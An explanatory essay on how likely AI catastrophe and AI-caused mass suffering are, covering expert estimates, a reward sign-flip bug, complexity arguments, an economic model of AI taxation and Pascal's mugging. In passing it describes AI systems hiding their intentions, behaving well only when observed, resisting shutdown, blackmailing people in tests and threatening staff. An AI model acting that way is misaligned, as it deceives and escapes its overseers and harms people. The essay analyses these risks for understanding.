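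For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and included an open question about what worried them most about AI, which allowed them to mention suffering. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggest that existential threats are not researchers' main concern. This is compatible with the other surveys, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation.

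### Estimates from AI companies

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is higher than most of these medians and covers a much shorter period. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, this is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from today's models low. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That might be because they know more, but companies may also promote people who take the risk seriously.

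Estimates that sound similar can refer to different events. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That outcome need not mean that everyone dies. Grey and Segerie list estimates from 10 to 99.9 per cent and note that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. A suffering outcome would count as doom under only some of these definitions.

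Nobody has a tested method for estimating these probabilities. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed reasonable, but said "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

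The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that such predictions confuse intelligence with power. An AI that tried to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face protests and lawsuits. This objection is weaker against an AI that hides its intentions until it no longer needs permission. But it applies more strongly to suffering than to extinction, because keeping people in misery would require controlling them for years, while killing them might take only one successful attack.

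### Guesses about suffering

An estimate often cited for s-risks comes from an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, considered whether a sign flip like OpenAI's 2019 error could cause a catastrophe worse than extinction. Another participant argued that developers would notice and switch the system off before it learned enough to stop them. Kokotajlo said this lowered his estimate about tenfold. When asked for his original estimate, he said he had no specific number in mind but would probably have said 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. That would put his revised estimate at about 1 in 30,000, with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000.

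The other participant put the probability at less than one in a million for a system that learned everything from a reversed reward. They thought the bug was more plausible in a system that was already capable when its developers gave it a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

An extinction estimate of 10 per cent is 3,000 times as large as 1 in 30,000, and between 300 and 30,000 times as large across Kokotajlo's whole range. If both outcomes affected everyone now alive, then at 1 in 30,000 the suffering from a sign flip would have to be more than 3,000 times as bad for each person as death to make it the greater concern. Some people would say that long and extreme suffering is that bad, and a sign flip might also create far more victims than there are people alive.

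The comparison is rough because Hubinger's 10 per cent covers one decade, Kokotajlo gave no date, and a sign flip is only one of many possible causes of suffering. Another online writer made what they called a wild guess that an s-risk is about a tenth as likely as several rival AIs becoming powerful at about the same time. If rival AIs had a 50 per cent chance of emerging, an s-risk would by this guess have a 5 per cent chance, which is 1,500 times Kokotajlo's figure for a sign flip.

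### Why suffering may be very unlikely

Most goals an AI could have do not involve people, and most that do involve people do not require them to suffer. A future full of happy people is also unlikely to arise by chance, but many people are trying to bring it about, while very few want a future full of misery. Those who do would also have to gain control of a powerful AI and keep it. The surveys of people who believe in eternal punishment make this less reassuring, but few respondents are likely ever to control such a system.

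Keeping people in misery also takes continuing effort. An AI would have to feed and guard them, or run them as software, for as long as the suffering lasted, whereas it would only have to kill them once. If it needed them for some task and had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a better method, it would keep them for ten years on average. Christiano thought an AI that cared slightly about people might spare them because keeping them alive would take few resources. That weakens this objection, but only if the AI already has a reason to want people to suffer.

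Training also pushes systems away from cruelty. Developers reward models for being helpful and penalise them for threats and abuse, and some recent models no longer blackmail people in tests. A model that emerged from training with distorted goals might well be indifferent to people, or kind to them in an odd way. Training can fail, and a model can learn to conceal its goals, but training meant to produce kindness is very unlikely to produce cruelty.

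Finally, most scenarios require several unlikely things to happen. For a sign flip to cause mass suffering, the AI must have an accurate account of what people value. An error must reverse that account and leave everything else working, the developers must fail to notice, and the AI must then become powerful enough to resist them. If each of these four steps had a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

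Long chains like this can also make a risk look too small. The steps may share a cause. For example, a company racing a rival might both make the mistake and skip the tests that would reveal it. If the first step had a 1 in 10 chance, and each of the three later steps had a 1 in 2 chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be 1 in 80. There may also be many routes to suffering. Twenty separate routes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, would add up to about 1 in 500.

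### The complexity argument

Some people have tried to quantify the idea of a narrow target. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and a goal's complexity is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that would specify it. Under a rule called the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, meaning its probability before considering any evidence. Keeping conscious humans in misery would surely take more than 200 bits to specify, so its prior probability would be below 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61.

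A small enough probability could offset even astronomical stakes. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^58 centuries (10^60 years) of simulated human life. If the probability that all those years would be miserable were 6 × 10^−61, the expected suffering would be 0.6 years, or about seven months for one person.

But 200 bits is very little information. At 8 bits per character, it is enough for 25 characters of ordinary computer text, the length of "Make all humans miserable" or "Answer questions politely". A full specification of either would be much longer, because the program would also have to define the words. By the same reasoning, a system that answers questions politely should have had a probability below 10^−60, yet hundreds of millions of people use one.

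The calculation wrongly treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible programs. Developers train systems on data that people have written and select those that do well at tasks people care about. When current systems fail, they usually pursue something related to what their developers rewarded. A goal that developers did not intend is therefore far more likely to involve people than a random one would be.

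That reply refutes the figure of 10^−60 but doesn't provide a better one. A goal such as a high recorded score or pictures of smiling faces can involve people without requiring any living ones. When a goal does require living people, its kind and cruel versions differ little in complexity. If changing "happy" to "miserable" took ten extra bits, the cruel goal would start out about a thousand times less likely than the kind one, and if it took one bit, only half as likely.

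Evidence from training should separate the probabilities of cruel and kind systems much further. Suppose a cruel system were only half as likely as a kind one to pass each of 100 independent tests. Passing them all would reduce the odds of cruelty by a factor of about 10^30. But a cruel system that behaved well whenever it was observed would pass as often as a kind one, and developers would learn nothing from the tests. The probability of cruelty therefore depends much more on how well developers can detect deception than on the length of its description.

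### Would an AI gain by trading with people?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the worst outcomes. It imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants zinc, which people own and produce. If governments can punish theft effectively, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only part of what people produce, because they can move to a rival's territory.

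If one AI controls everyone, Thompson expects it to behave like a ruler who lives on taxes. Taking everything would leave people less able to produce and give them less reason to. Suppose the AI could take 100 units this year and only 10 in each later year, or tax people 40 units every year. Let δ be the value it places now on a unit it will receive next year. Taxation is worth 40/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ), so taxation is better if δ is more than two thirds. Thompson thinks an AI would easily be that patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan.

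Even an AI with only one chance to take people's zinc might not get much by force, because people could refuse to produce more than they needed for themselves unless it paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares little about the future.

Thompson also considers slavery, arguing that an owner who wanted as much output as possible would provide food, healthcare and education, and would avoid torture if it made people less productive. This is a reasonable argument against expecting pointless cruelty, but an AI that needed human labour could still keep people productive and miserable, as factory farms do with hens.

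The model also assumes that people are worth keeping. If the AI in the example could replace them with machines that produced 50 units a year, it would gain more by taking everything at once, however patient it was, because it could collect only 40 in taxes. Thompson points out that an AI might leave simple work to people even if it could do the work better, because its own computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. That would protect people only until the AI could build cheap machines to do the same work.

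The economic argument therefore counts more clearly against extinction than against suffering. It gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but a reason to avoid mistreating them only to the extent that mistreatment reduces output. It also provides no protection against an AI that wants people to suffer for its own reasons.

### Pascal's mugging

Even a tiny probability of a large enough harm can seem to outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In one example, a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture 10^30 people unless a passer-by hands over $5. If the passer-by gives the story a probability of 10^−15, the expected number of victims is 10^15, so paying seems to be the right choice. The stranger can offset any further doubt by threatening more people.

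Some people discussing sign flips thought the worry about them was a mugging of this kind. One participant would give the stranger's claim a probability of about one in a million and still refuse to pay. To justify a lower number, a person would need to be able to make a million similar judgements and be wrong only once, which hardly anyone could do. So "one in a million" may just be the smallest number people feel comfortable using, and this participant thought nobody should act on a probability chosen for that reason.

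Another participant replied that their own estimate had a concrete basis, because a sign error had already happened at a major AI company. An extra hour spent checking the code might have prevented it. They thought even a one-in-a-million risk was too high for an outcome this bad, and that the remedy would take little effort.

Participants also disagreed about whether the mugging was a good comparison. A mugger profits when people give in, so refusing to pay discourages other muggers, whereas a programming bug has nothing to gain. One reader therefore preferred the name "finite Pascal's wager". The participant who had refused to pay the mugger replied that they would also reject a religious wager in which nobody was trying to exploit them.

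A small probability can justify some responses more easily than others. At 1 in 30,000, a disaster that affected everyone now alive would have about 270,000 expected victims. That is ample reason to check the code, even without counting trillions of possible future minds. Abandoning alignment research would be much harder to justify, because the research also reduces a risk of extinction that many experts put at several per cent. One participant feared that warnings about sign flips would do more harm than good, even if the risk really were 1 in 30,000, because they would make machine-learning researchers think all concerns about AI were crazy.

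The objection is much stronger when the probability is something like 10^−60. At that scale, almost any action could have opposite effects that are just as likely, and nobody can tell which is larger. People can keep such tiny probabilities from dominating their decisions by limiting how bad they consider any outcome, or by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Both solutions are somewhat arbitrary. A limit implies that adding more victims hardly matters beyond some point, and a threshold can lead someone to ignore many small risks that add up to a large one.

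### From suffering in general to builders in particular

An AI that singled out its builders would have to meet every condition for making people suffer, plus one more. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| People permanently lose control of an AI | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
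| The AI keeps some people alive | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Those people live in misery | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| The AI chose them because they built it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |

With these numbers, human suffering under an uncontrolled AI is 20 times as likely as suffering aimed at builders. The totals are very sensitive to the guesses. If every step were three times as likely, the final probability would be about 1 in 120, and if every step were a third as likely, it would be about 1 in 800,000. But suffering aimed at builders can never be more likely than human suffering under an uncontrolled AI, because it is one form of that suffering.

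Suffering here means suffering on any scale. The suffering of a few thousand builders would be too small to count as an s-risk, so an outcome limited to them could in principle be more likely than an s-risk. Such an outcome might not even require a permanent loss of control, since an AI could threaten an engineer or trap some of its company's staff in a building without defeating the rest of humanity. But other people could then rescue the victims and shut the system down, so the suffering would be unlikely to last for years.

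The table leaves out builders who suffer for some other reason, so it does not show that they are safer than anyone else.

### For readers who find this distressing

Many people found the warnings of September 2026 upsetting. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days, and Forlini (2026) wrote that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The estimates behind these warnings are guesses, and those about suffering are the least reliable. Kokotajlo, for example, lowered his estimate for suffering tenfold during one conversation.

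Numbers like these don't justify drastic personal decisions. Someone who keeps worrying about them can stop reading about the subject for a while and talk to a friend or a doctor, without making any of these outcomes more likely.
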